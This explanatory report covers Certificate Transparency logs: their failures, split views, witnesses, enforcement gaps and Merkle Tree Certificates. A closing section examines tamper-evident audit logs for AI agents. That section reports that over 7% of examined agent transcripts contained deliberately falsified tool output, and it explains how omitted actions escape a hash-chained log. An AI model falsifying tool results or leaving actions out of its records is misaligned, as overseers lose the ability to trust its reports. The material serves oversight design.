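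Ben Laurie argued in the discussion that followed that nobody could comply with Chrome's policy as written. An operator facing a flood of valid certificates has to fall behind or reject some, and the policy seemed to forbid both. Ryan Sleevi replied for Chrome that an operator could reject submissions as long as the log stayed available 99% of the time, which leaves about seven hours of downtime a month. Google's engineers had closed Aviator to some submissions for almost five hours that day without announcing it, but they did so too late to meet the deadline.

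Google was now judging its own log, Aviator. Rob Stradling feared that dropping it would discourage other organisations from running logs, and asked who could comply if Google couldn't. Sleevi (2016), in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, announced that a single missed deadline did not justify removal. Google's log team still agreed to close Aviator to new certificates, to address any suspicion of favouritism.

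Closing a log this way, called freezing, leaves its old SCTs valid and makes them easier to check. The operator publishes a final tree head, and anyone can copy the whole log. If a certificate has an SCT from the log but isn't in the copy, the operator has broken its promise to log it.

### A signing key that may have been stolen

DigiCert had planned to stop signing with its log CT2 on 1 May 2020 but pushed the date back (DigiCert, 2020). On the evening of 2 May, an intruder got in through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. Rowley (2020) reported the intrusion publicly the next day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The server that managed the log's machines was open to the whole internet, and the intruder could have used it to get the log's signing key. DigiCert doubted that this had happened, because the intruder was running unrelated programs on the machines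 and didn't seem to know what the machines were for. But it had no proof either way, so it assumed the intruder had taken the key.

Someone with a log's signing key could sign an SCT with any date for a certificate that no log had ever received. The tree of hashes doesn't prevent this, because a browser that receives the SCT doesn't check the tree.

Chrome stopped treating CT2 as a log in good standing on 19 May. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome treats nearly every log incident as deliberate because it can't tell accidental misbehaviour from intentional. Chrome "retired" CT2 rather than removing it completely, so SCTs dated before 4 May still counted towards the number a certificate needs, provided that at least one other SCT came from a log in good standing. O'Brien estimated that complete removal would have made millions of certificates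 fail.

An outsider pointed out that the cut-off came about a day after the break-in. O'Brien answered that an earlier date would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, because the protection comes from the other SCT. That is true, but a forged SCT dated before the cut-off would still have counted, so an attacker with the CT2 key would have needed the help of only one more log.

### One wrong bit

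On 30 June 2021 a monitor run by Andrew Ayer raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a DigiCert log for certificates expiring in 2022. The top hash it calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the one DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how the search narrowed to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert reported that this entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the tree head. Ayer then flipped the bits of the entry's correct hash one at a time until the result fitted the tree. The first byte of the hash should have been 10110111, but the log had stored 10110110.

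DigiCert couldn't simply correct the bit, as it could have in an ordinary database. Changing the entry to match the wrong hash would have left the tree intact, but finding data with a chosen SHA-256 hash is computationally infeasible. Correcting the hash would have changed every hash above it, including the top hash, which DigiCert had already signed. Signing the new top hash would have produced two contradictory tree heads for the same tree size, which is the evidence that would show an operator had cheated.

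The property that exposes tampering therefore also makes innocent errors permanent. In a message to the policy mailing list, Andrew Ayer contrasted the Yeti 2022 error with an earlier fault in Nimbus 2018. That log's tree was sound but it was sending readers the wrong entries, so its operator could fix the fault by sending the right ones. Yeti 2022 instead stopped accepting certificates, and Chrome retired it. Websites were unaffected because their certificates also carried SCTs from other logs.

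### Thirty minutes in August 2026

Overload also hit Tuscolo2026h2, a log in the newer static format, nearly ten years after Aviator. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how a program that copies certificates between logs raised submissions from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The extra traffic slowed the database of recent entries that the log uses to avoid adding duplicates. Incoming requests then queued before reaching the process that adds entries to the tree. From 00:27 to 00:56 UTC the log rejected most submissions, and some of those it accepted took up to 80 seconds. It recovered as soon as an engineer blocked the program's addresses.

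No accepted certificate was lost or published late, and people reading the log were unaffected. Aviator had signed SCTs for its whole backlog and then failed to publish the entries on time. Tuscolo's software signs an SCT only after it has published the entry, so an overloaded log may delay certificate authorities or turn them away, but it doesn't leave a signed promise unmet. Ayer recommends publishing before signing for every log, along with simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes, and estimates that the three together would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A rule for another kind of log could also require operators to publish each entry before issuing a receipt for it.

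The certificate authority still needs another log to submit to. Stradling said in April 2026 that Sectigo used a fixed list of logs, which staff adjusted by hand when one was having problems. Log operators may also have few people available to respond. On the night of the Tuscolo incident, the alarm went off within about a minute, but Valsorda's phone had run out of battery, and one engineer dealt with the problem alone.

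### Two versions of the same log

None of these repairs would stop an operator who wanted to cheat. Suppose an operator is working with an attacker who has a false certificate for a bank. The operator keeps two trees. It uses the first, which contains the false certificate, to answer anyone on the victim's side who asks for proof of inclusion. It shows monitors only the second, which omits the certificate. Both trees grow properly and every proof in each is valid, so the bank's monitor finds nothing wrong.

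A log presents a split view when it shows different versions of its contents to different users. This is detected only if someone obtains a tree head from each version and finds that no consistency proof can connect them. In 2016, Sleevi described split views as unforgivable but treated missed deadlines as something to weigh case by case. Still, it can be hard to tell whether a split view was deliberate. Ayer's list includes two operators who produced contradictory tree heads by accident, one because it reused a log's key for a test log in 2016 and the other because its test system was connected to the live one in 2020.

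Laurie and colleagues saw the problem when they wrote the original specification. They wanted all parties that use the logs to "gossip", or exchange the tree heads they had seen, but left the method to a separate document. In *CTng*, a design presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Kong, James and colleagues report that nobody has standardised or deployed the proposals made since. They conclude that the standard still assumes honest logs.

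Part of the reason is privacy, since sharing SCTs would expose users' browsing history. Tree heads reveal less, but an operator could track visitors by giving each a slightly different one. Gossip also needs a channel that the attacker doesn't control, and no party was clearly responsible for building one.

Detecting split views was also less urgent than the theory suggests, because an operator doesn't yet need to maintain two trees to deceive a browser. It can sign an SCT and leave the certificate out of the log. *RFC 9162*, the revised standard, allows a website to send an inclusion proof with its SCTs. If browsers required this proof, leaving the certificate out would no longer work, and a cheating operator would need a split view.

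### Auditing, gossip and witnesses

Browser makers first addressed the omission of certificates from logs. In March 2021, Chrome started SCT auditing, in which browsers query Google to check whether certificates they have encountered are in the logs. According to Kong and colleagues, Chrome audits only a small proportion of SCTs. Each query matches many certificates, so Google can't tell exactly which site the user visited.

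*Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) connects Chrome's decision to drop the requirement to auditing, which covers certificates wherever the certificate authority logged them. With auditing, Google no longer had to run a log itself to have some check on each certificate.

Sampling detects large attacks much more reliably than small ones. Suppose browsers audited one connection in 10,000. An attack on the scale of DigiNotar's, with about 300,000 connections, would trigger about 30 checks. An attack on 100 dissidents, each connecting once, would have about a 1% chance of triggering any. Auditing also depends on comparing the victim's SCT with an honest copy of the log, and in this scheme Google supplies the copy.

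Gossip would add a way to compare tree heads that doesn't depend on one company. If browsers, monitors and websites exchanged tree heads widely enough, an operator would have to isolate its victims indefinitely to maintain a split view. But gossip exposes a split view only after the operator has shown it to someone, and someone still has to act on the conflicting tree heads.

A witness compares tree heads earlier, before browsers and monitors rely on them. It keeps the latest tree head it has seen from a log and countersigns a new one only if it has checked that the log has just added entries. A browser or monitor can then refuse any tree head without enough countersignatures. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and a tree head needs 10 of them. Two conflicting tree heads would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness won't do that, so the operator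 would need the help of at least five dishonest ones. Witnesses don't read the certificates, so their work takes few resources, but they wouldn't notice a false certificate that the log displayed openly.

Kong and colleagues propose something close to this, but give the job to the monitors. Each monitor collects the updates from every log and certificate authority and passes them to the others, so that contradictory versions reach the same monitor. The monitors then sign the agreed contents with a joint signature that no small group can produce. A browser downloads the result from any monitor ahead of time and checks certificates against it. A certificate that an operator had promised to log but left out would fail this check, even with a valid SCT. An authority would need to submit each certificate to only one log.

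In tests on modest hardware, the prototype handled more certificates than the whole web issues, using 32 monitors of which up to eight could be dishonest. The guarantee holds only within that limit, which must be less than half the monitors, so a system run by the 13 organisations that Kong and colleagues count as running monitors today could tolerate at most six dishonest ones. The design would replace trust in log operators with trust in a majority of monitors, which is easier to justify because no single party can break it. But it would also make browsers depend on organisations that mostly volunteer their services and whose searches have missed certificates.

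### Eight operators and who pays them

*Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) found that Chrome and Apple relied entirely on logs from five operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. It questioned whether five operators provided enough redundancy. Let's Encrypt had qualified with Google only in October 2019. Kong and colleagues count six operators. A mailing list discussion of Valsorda's figures in April 2026 mentions eight, the original five plus Geomys, IPng and TrustAsia.

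Most large authorities still relied on three of the eight operators, so the system was less spread out than it might seem. DigiCert used its own logs and Google's, and Sectigo did much the same, so each relied on Google for an outside record of what it had issued. Google's own authority was still using a submission library written for a rule, since abolished, that required one Google log. *Static CT Logs* (Suvorov, 2026) found that most of the newer logs ran one of two programs, Sunlight or TesseraCT, so one bug could affect several operators at once.

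Nobody pays an operator for each certificate it records. Google, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia are also certificate authorities, and they need working logs to sell or give away certificates that browsers accept. Let's Encrypt asks for sponsors and donations to support its logs. IPng's website names three people as the operators of its logs. The arrangement is cheap for browser makers and the public, but it weakens the threat of removal. Because a log is mostly an expense, an operator has less to lose from being dropped from the log list than a certificate authority has from being dropped from the root store, which costs it its business.

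The operators' workload was also growing. Korzhitskii and Carlsson report that the logs tracked by Google grew from about 3 billion entries in January 2019 to more than 7.5 billion a year later. Growth like this could cause failures in logs that used the older database design, such as DigiCert's Yeti logs. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) announced the end of two Yeti logs after database failures that DigiCert couldn't repair.

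Yeti 2025 then became too slow to read. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, a discussion from April 2025, Bas Westerbaan reported downloading about 70 entries a second when he needed 120 to keep up. The backlog was already about 100 million entries, and at those rates it grew by more than 4 million a day. A false certificate in the backlog might have gone unread for weeks, even though the log had recorded it correctly.

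DigiCert considered adding up to 12 machines to the Yeti2025 log's database. In *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*, it said it could add only one at a time and that each might take a day, and it asked the community to tolerate far more downtime than Chrome's policy allowed. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, announced the log's retirement in July after unrecoverable errors.

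The savings that led Let's Encrypt to switch to static logs have also attracted small operators, which is probably the best answer to concentration so far. But static logs don't solve the problem for readers as long as most authorities stay with the older ones. In mid-2026, the monitor run by Cloudflare, a large reader of logs, measured average uptime of 93% over 90 days for Tiger2026h2, a Sectigo log in the older format. Chrome makes its own measurements, so this doesn't prove that the log broke the 99% rule.

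### How browsers limit the damage

Browser makers write their policies expecting that logs will fail. Only one of the logs that signed a certificate's SCTs has to be in good standing when the browser checks, while the others only need to have been in good standing when the certificate authority obtained their SCTs. The failure of one log therefore can't disable a website. Longer-lived certificates need more SCTs because their logs have more time to fail.

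At least once, every log that a certificate relied on was gone before the certificate expired. On 3 May 2022 Doug Beattie of GlobalSign replied to O'Brien, in *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022*, that Chrome was blocking a customer's site. The site's certificate dated from March 2020, was valid for 27 months, and carried four SCTs, which was more than the minimum. Two came from the Google logs that Chrome had just retired, and the other two came from CT2 and Yeti 2022. Shorter certificate lifetimes make such a failure much less likely.

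Requiring several SCTs protects better against breakdowns than against dishonesty, because the certificate authority chooses the logs and a corrupt authority would choose corrupt ones. It needs the help of only two recognised log operators, or one if it runs a recognised log itself, however honest the others are. Adding operators makes the system more reliable but also gives a corrupt authority more candidates to approach. Auditing or witnesses have to guard against this collusion.

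Chrome also requires each new log to accept only certificates that expire within a set period. This keeps logs from growing forever, limits the damage from a failure like Yeti 2022's, and lets an operator close a log once everything in it has expired. The drawback is that new logs must regularly replace old ones. *Call for 2027 Log Shards* records that on 7 November 2025 Apple listed only Sectigo's logs as usable for 2027, apart from two other operators' 2026 logs that extended a few weeks into the new year. A contributor to *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* complained that operators had sometimes mishandled shutdowns, and asked Chrome to retire logs on or before the day they go offline.

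Before accepting a log, Google Chrome tests whether it is available, only grows, and looks the same from every point of view. Operators must also accept test certificates from a special Google root, so that Google can time how long the log takes to add them. These tests continue as long as the log is listed. They partly defend against split views, but a careful dishonest operator would show Google's monitors a version of the log with no sign of tampering.

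Log operators have some power over certificate authorities, because an authority that no log accepts can't issue certificates that work. Chrome therefore expects logs to accept every authority in its root store. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) set out a similar rule. In response, an operator of the IPng logs said that some of them still used their original copy of the list of authorities, because updating it required a disruptive restart. Chrome's representative replied that the duty to accept every authority was continuous. Mozilla allows some flexibility if the operator explains the delay and commits to a date. It also reserves the right to disqualify a log that is on Google's list of logs.

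The penalty has been the hardest part of the policy to write. Chrome weighed the circumstances of Aviator's failure in 2016, then announced in 2020 that it would treat nearly all failures alike. *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) introduced rules on 3 October 2025 that explain how Chrome assesses an incident's severity and how it is likely to respond. They also clarify what operators must do to detect and handle incidents. The rules took effect immediately but apply only to later incidents. Operators now have a better idea of what to expect, although Google alone still decides how to respond.

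## Closing the routes around enforcement

Even a perfectly run log protects only people whose software requires proof that a certificate was logged. The main browsers require this proof, but many other programs that rely on certificates don't. Someone with a false certificate can therefore keep it out of the logs and use it against one of those programs.

| Software or setting | What happens to a certificate without proof of logging |
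|---|---|
| Current versions of Chrome, Firefox and Safari | It fails |
| The same browsers after 60 or 70 days without an up-to-date log list | It works |
| Apps that use Apple's networking frameworks | It fails |
| Android apps | It can fail on Android 16 and later, which have a built-in check |
| Command-line tools such as curl and git | It works |
| Most DNS clients | It works |
| Chrome on a company's devices, with an exemption for the site or authority | It works |
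| Any device with a private authority's root installed | It works if that authority signed it |

### Programs that never check

Apple's response to eMudhra's weak keys, discovered in October 2026, left some programs on the Mac unprotected. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* explains that from 19 October the company blocked the affected certificates in Safari, Mail and apps that use its networking frameworks. The block did not cover curl and git, which developers use to fetch data and code, because they rely on a separate file of trusted roots.

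*Apple's git still trusts the compromised eMudhra certificates* (2026) offered a harmless test. A server posed as the code host GitHub, using a github.com certificate from one of the compromised intermediates, and an unpatched copy of git accepted the certificate and downloaded code from the server. A real attacker with access to the user's network could have altered the code or stolen login tokens. The addresses of the test sites for curl contain the letters "noct", presumably for "no CT", so curl apparently accepted certificates that were not in any log.

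Apple learned of the compromise on 17 October. Its update of 26 October left the tools vulnerable and undid a fix that some users had made by hand. AppleInsider's *Four no more* (2026) reported on 4 November that macOS 27.3 had completed the block, 18 days after the warning. A block also helps only after somebody discovers the problem, which took about 17 months here. A logging check would have protected these tools throughout, unless the attacker had been willing to publish the false certificate.

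Other software will take longer to fix. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* quotes Filippo Valsorda predicting a "very, very long tail" of connected devices, forgotten Linux machines and unmaintained tools that carry their own copies of the root list.

Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, noted that Chrome and Firefox stop enforcing Certificate Transparency if their list of logs is more than 70 days old. Bailey Basile replied that Apple devices do the same after 60 days without confirming that they have the latest version. The suspension keeps software with an old list from rejecting good certificates that rely on newer logs. It also lets an attacker who can block a browser's updates for ten weeks switch off the check, although a browser that out of date probably has worse security problems.

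### Private authorities and uneven root stores

A company can run its own certificate authority and install that authority's root on its computers. Chrome's and Apple's logging rules apply only to publicly trusted certificates, so the company can keep its private ones out of the logs. It can also configure Chrome on its managed devices to skip the logging check for particular sites or authorities.

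These exemptions do little harm to outsiders, whose browsers don't trust the private root. The risk is to people who use the company's devices. A private authority can usually sign for any domain, including a bank's, so an employer can read its staff's encrypted traffic without leaving any trace in the logs. The logging check would give staff little protection anyway, because someone who can install a root on a device can probably change its other settings too. An exemption that works only on equipment its holder controls is much easier to justify than one that applies wherever the certificate is used.

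Differences between root stores are harder to justify. Google's June 2026 rule binds only the authorities in Chrome's store, so it would not have applied to Fina CA, which Microsoft trusted but Google did not. A Windows program that relied on Microsoft's list and didn't check for logging would have accepted an unlogged Fina certificate. The false certificates for 1.1.1.1 came to light only because Fina had logged them.

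Removing an authority from a root store may not be enough either. Each of eMudhra's six compromised website intermediates had two certificates, one leading to eMudhra's own root and the other to a Sectigo root. Software that dropped eMudhra's root but kept Sectigo's would still have accepted a forged certificate until someone blocked the path to Sectigo's root.

### Apps that copied Chrome's check

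Some app developers tried to close the gap with third-party code libraries that imitated Chrome's check and downloaded Chrome's list of recognised logs from Google. *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* says that Google's terms forbid this use of the list. Google publishes it so that certificate authorities know where to submit certificates and monitors know which logs to read.

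The libraries did not keep up with changes to the logs. Several times, Google had to update Chrome's list of logs, and the update caused severe failures in other companies' apps. When Google tried to withdraw an old version of the list, many apps broke again.

Google therefore froze the versions that the libraries download. It will keep serving them until at least July 2027 but won't add new logs. The frozen lists will gradually become useless as the logs on them reach the end of their date ranges. An app that uses the older list will find no valid combination of SCTs for a certificate that expires in 2027 or later. For the newer list, the cut-off is 1 July 2027.

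For apps whose users won't update in time, Google added two imitation logs to the frozen lists and published their private keys. These "mimics" record nothing, but a developer can download the keys, sign one SCT from each mimic for the app's certificate, and keep the app working. An attacker can do the same with a false certificate, and the app will accept it. The app still checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, so it has the same protection as an app that never required logging.

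Google couldn't contact every developer, so it scheduled deliberate failures between July and November 2026. Each would last up to four hours, with at most one every two weeks. During each failure, the list would contain only the mimics, and apps that weren't ready would stop connecting. In a later notice, Google told developers that the libraries "no longer offer any security benefit" and could only cause more failures.

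Google published keys that defeat the check, even though it had made logging compulsory, because it needed to be able to change Chrome's list quickly. It had never agreed to support other developers' apps. It could have maintained a separate, stable list for them, but if an intruder stole a log's signing key, Google would have had to either leave that log on the list until every app had updated or break the apps again.

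Someone has to update every copy of a check like this and decide what it should do if the updates stop. Without updates, browsers let certificates through, which gives attackers a reason to block the updates. The libraries kept enforcing an old list, which blocked legitimate connections and created pressure to weaken the check. Google now advises developers to leave the check to the operating system, whose maker already sends out updates.

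### Keeping server names private

Honest organisations also have a reason to avoid public logging. A certificate contains the names of the servers it covers, and anyone can read them in the logs. A name such as vpn-test.example.com may show an intruder where to start, and the name of an unannounced product may alert a competitor. The owner can't withdraw a name later, because the log is structured so that entries can't be deleted, and other people may already have copied the name.

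Several proposals would have redacted part of the domain name in the log. In one, the entry for payroll.example.com would have contained a placeholder instead of "payroll". GlobalSign's Doug Beattie suggested logging only an intermediate certificate restricted to example.com. The revised standard adopted neither approach, and Chromium refuses both.

The argument for redaction is that the owner of example.com, whom the system is meant to warn, would still learn about every certificate under that domain. Outsiders have little need to know what a company calls its payroll server. The main argument against it is that an attacker or a careless authority could hide names too, and an owner who saw a partly hidden entry might not be able to tell an impostor's certificate from a colleague's. Matching the public key against a record of orders, as Cloudflare does, would solve that problem, but few companies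 have a complete record.

Outsiders would lose even more. Some of the CrossCert certificates that Andrew Ayer discovered were for example.com itself, which would have stayed visible, but many of Fina's faults were in the full names, which would have been hidden. Symantec's name-stripping option is another warning, because some large public sites selected it by mistake.

For public websites, the opponents of redaction have the better argument, because the names are hardly secret and strangers reading them have found much of the evidence against certificate authorities. The arguments are more evenly balanced for internal servers, but those can often use a private certificate authority. A wildcard certificate also keeps individual names out of the logs, but someone who steals its key from one server can impersonate every other server it covers.

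### Issuing a certificate by logging it

Today an authority signs a certificate after log operators have promised to publish it. In the draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe a new certificate format that makes logging part of issuance. They work at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, a company that runs logs.

The immediate reason for the change is the size of signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures that certificates use now, and quantum-resistant ones are much larger. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420. With ML-DSA-44, an authority's signature and two SCTs would therefore add 7,260 bytes to a connection. Google announced in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that it had no immediate plan to add conventional certificates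 with quantum-resistant signatures to Chrome's root store.

Under the draft, issuance works as follows:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, as it does now.
2. It adds an entry to a log that it runs itself. The entry contains the domain names, the dates and a hash of the applicant's public key.
3. It signs the top hash of the tree, or of a section of it, and so takes responsibility for every entry underneath.
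4. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures. Some of them are mirrors, which also publish a full copy of the log.
5. The authority combines the certificate's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures into a finished certificate.

The browser checks the proof and the signatures itself, so it no longer relies on a promise to publish the certificate later. If the browser requires a mirror's signature, the mirror must already have a copy of the entry.

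Sites can also use a smaller certificate with no signatures. The browser maker checks the logs in advance and sends browsers the top hashes of recent sections, so the site needs to send only the certificate's details and an inclusion proof. For a section of about a million entries, that proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. This version becomes available some time after issuance and works only in browsers with recent updates, so sites also need the full version.

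Google plans to introduce the format in three phases:

| Phase | Chrome's plan |
|---|---|
| Under way in February 2026 | An experiment with Cloudflare in which a conventional certificate backs up every connection |
| First quarter of 2027 | Established log operators help launch the first public Merkle Tree Certificates |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Other authorities can join a new root store for this format only, and sites can opt in to protection against weaker certificates |

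Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). *Let's Encrypt Commits to Merkle Tree Certificates for Post-Quantum HTTPS* (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt, which issued 54.4% of public certificates in early 2026, aims to have a test service in late 2026 and to be fully ready in 2027.

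### Certificates that last a week

Most of the new certificates will probably expire after seven days. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) explains that Chrome's draft policy allows up to 47 days, but that Chrome expects an authority's main signing key to issue only seven-day certificates. Apple has announced a seven-day limit.

Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage when revocation is slow. In the domain hijacks of September 2026, five false certificates remained valid for more than six and a half days after they appeared in the logs. Seven-day certificates would have expired within hours of that point, even without revocation. But an attacker who still controlled the domain could have requested new ones.

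Ristić expects sites to renew after about four days, which leaves three days to fix a failed renewal, or about one if the failure falls on a weekend. At that rate, each site would need about 90 certificates a year, compared with six if it renewed every 60 days. Monitors that can't filter out routine renewals would send many more alerts that nobody reads.

### Gaps in the new design

An authority could build a tree of these certificates and show it to nobody, so Google overstates the tree's effect in saying that an authority can't issue one without adding it to a public tree. A program that checked only the authority's signature would accept a certificate that no outsider had seen. The browser makes the tree public by refusing certificates without an outside cosigner's signature. *Welcome to mtcs@* (DeBlasio, 2026) says Chrome will require signatures from the authority and from one mirror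 that a different organisation runs. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) says Apple will require three cosignatures.

Under Chrome's rule, a dishonest authority would still need only one dishonest mirror operator to hide a certificate. If the authority showed different trees to two honest mirrors, both versions would be public, and a monitor that compared them would detect the difference. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise monitors to check every cosigner that browsers trust.

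The design should make logs easier to fund and read. Chrome will initially expect every authority to run a mirror that all the others can use, so the system will depend less on volunteers. Benjamin and colleagues explain that each entry will appear in only one log, and a monitor that has downloaded it from one mirror won't need to fetch it from another.

But the evidence may not last as long. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) asks operators in the test programme to keep entries for at least 14 days after a certificate expires, so an entry for a seven-day certificate could disappear three weeks after issuance. Fina's first false certificate for 1.1.1.1 went unreported for 561 days, long enough for such an entry to be lost unless an outsider had saved a copy. The production rules may be stricter, and the draft standard gives six months as an example. Any logging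 mandate should base its retention period on how long faults take to be discovered, which may be much longer than the entries stay in use.

Researchers will also see less in each entry. A domain owner can still recognise an unfamiliar key from its hash, but someone searching for weak keys will have to collect the keys from websites or certificate authorities. The server names remain public, so the privacy complaint still applies.

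The new format won't help programs that never check for logging. Sites will need conventional certificates for some time to support older software, and an attacker can use a false one against any program that still accepts them. Private authorities will remain outside the public logs. Google also plans to publish a list of the cosigners Chrome recognises, which app developers might copy as they copied the log list.

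## Recording what an AI agent did

The certificate in a log has the same essential contents as the one the browser relies on. An attacker who wants Chrome to accept a false certificate therefore has to submit its contents to a log operator, which leaves evidence of the attack. An agent log, by contrast, contains descriptions of events, and somebody has to write them. If an agent pays an invoice, the money moves even if the log misdescribes the payment or omits it.

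The hash tree therefore proves less about agents than about certificates. An outsider with an inclusion proof for a certificate can examine the certificate itself, but an inclusion proof for an agent's action shows only that somebody submitted a description and that nobody has changed it since. A false entry in an agent log also protects whoever wrote it, whereas a false certificate in a log is evidence against the authority that signed it. The value of an agent log depends mainly on its capture points, the places in the system where somebody writes down what the agent did.

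### Four capture points

Most agents work in a loop. The agent software sends a model the task and the history so far, and the model replies with text or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Some companies route tool calls through a gateway, a separate program that checks permissions before a call reaches a bank, mail server or other service.

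| Capture point | What it sees | What its record can miss | Who could countersign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, the model's replies and requested tool calls, and tool results as the agent software passes them back | Whether a tool really ran; calls to another provider's model | The agent's operator, by signing each request |
| Agent software | Instructions, approvals, tool calls, results and local commands | Anything that its operator, an intruder or the agent itself leaves out or alters | The model provider and the receiving services, by signing their replies |
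| Tool gateway | The calls and results that pass through it | Local commands, connections that go round it, and the reason for a call | The receiving service |
| Receiving service | The request as it arrived, and its effect | What the agent was told, and what it did elsewhere | The user, by signing an approval that travels with the request |

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services each record their own part of an interaction. Tools and services would record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". An agent's own record can still help find faults, but it can't settle a dispute with a third party.

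Countersignatures limit what each party can invent. If a bank signs its reply to every payment order, the agent software can't make up a confirmation, although it can still leave out a real one. No outside party signs the result of a local command, such as one that deletes files. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts examined after the 2026 Hugging Face hacking incident contained tool output that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators saw no successful edit of the source record, but an append-only log would still have preserved the false output.

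Who controls the capture points also matters. A company whose agent works on the company's own database may run the agent software, the gateway and the database, which leaves the model provider as the only outsider. If the company also built the model, it controls all four records, and a match between them doesn't independently confirm what the agent did.

### An agent reads an email and pays an invoice

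Suppose a small company lets its agent pay supplier invoices of up to €5,000. An email arrives with an invoice for €4,800. The agent reads it and prepares the payment, a manager approves it on a phone, and the bank pays. The email came from an impostor, and the account number on the invoice belongs to a thief. Six parties or programs could each produce part of the story:

| Source | Record it could produce |
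|---|---|
| Approval app | The manager's instruction, the screen the manager saw, and the decision |
| Mail service | The message, and the time at which the agent's account opened it |
| Model provider | The email's text as the model received it, and the payment the model proposed |
| Agent software | All the steps in order, including the approval |
| Tool gateway | The call to the payment tool and the bank's reply |
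| Bank | The order, the account it credited, and the credential that authorised it |

With all six records, an investigator could trace the account number to the email and check whether the approval screen showed that number. The bank's record alone would show little more than that an authorised customer made a payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz complain that ordinary transaction logs seldom connect a payment to the instruction and approvals behind it.

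Logs usually number their entries, so removing one later would leave a visible gap. But if the agent software never records the payment, the payment never gets a number, and there is no gap. Entry 16 describes the agent opening the email, entry 17 describes it filing the email away, and every hash is correct, just as if the agent had read the invoice and not paid it.

Only a comparison with another party's record can reveal that an agent's log omits an action. For example, a bank may have a record of a payment that the log lacks. DigiNotar first noticed its rogue certificates through this kind of comparison. The comparison can also reveal a falsified result, such as a confirmation in the agent's log for a payment that the bank never received.

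An auditor can match the two records of a single payment by amount and time, but matching thousands of actions across several companies requires a shared identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose attaching an "audit context" to each request, with a number for the whole task, a reference to the preceding event, and the chain of people and agents who passed the work along. If the bank's record has a task number but the agent's log has no payment under that number, the log is missing an entry. A payment with no task number is also suspicious if the bank can tell an agent's request from a person's.

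None of this helps much if the receiving party won't cooperate. If an agent forwards the company's mail to a thief's server, the company can't rely on the thief to keep an honest record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties. The best remaining evidence would come from a gateway that controls the agent's only connection to the outside.

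### What the prototypes could and couldn't record

Several researchers have built working recorders, and their measurements suggest that protecting entries is cheap and capturing everything is hard. The recorder in Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, is about 1,500 lines of code that intercept an agent's tool calls. Each entry has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
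- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had read
- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task, if any

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. The recorder groups entries into batches and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then publishes to a public blockchain a hash that commits to the batch and all earlier ones.

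On synthetic workloads this added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing the hashes cost $2.30 for 100,000 events in batches of 100. The system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork of the entries in the tests, with no false alarms. Because it stores information in separate fields, a search for decisions by the agent's safety checks returned only relevant entries, whereas only 1.3% of plain text search results were relevant.

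The blockchain is meant for companies that have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if the companies have chosen an auditor in advance. A mandate could settle that choice by naming the acceptable logs.

The recorder protects only the events that reach it, and the design explicitly does not aim for a complete record. If an intruder takes over the machine, the published hashes still protect the older entries, but the intruder can write anything in the new ones.

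*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested the completeness of records made by a system of the same name. The system recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. The ten test scenarios also listed other kinds of evidence that a complete record should contain. Measured against those lists, completeness averaged only 65%, because NovaFabric did not yet capture some categories of event. The tester could calculate this score only by knowing in advance what should have been recorded, and an auditor of a real agent has no such list.

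Another limit of NovaFabric is that whoever holds its signing key can sign a false record, which neither hashing nor any later check will detect. Current practice is weaker still. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven tools that companies use to trace agents' actions and found none that made its stored traces tamper-evident.

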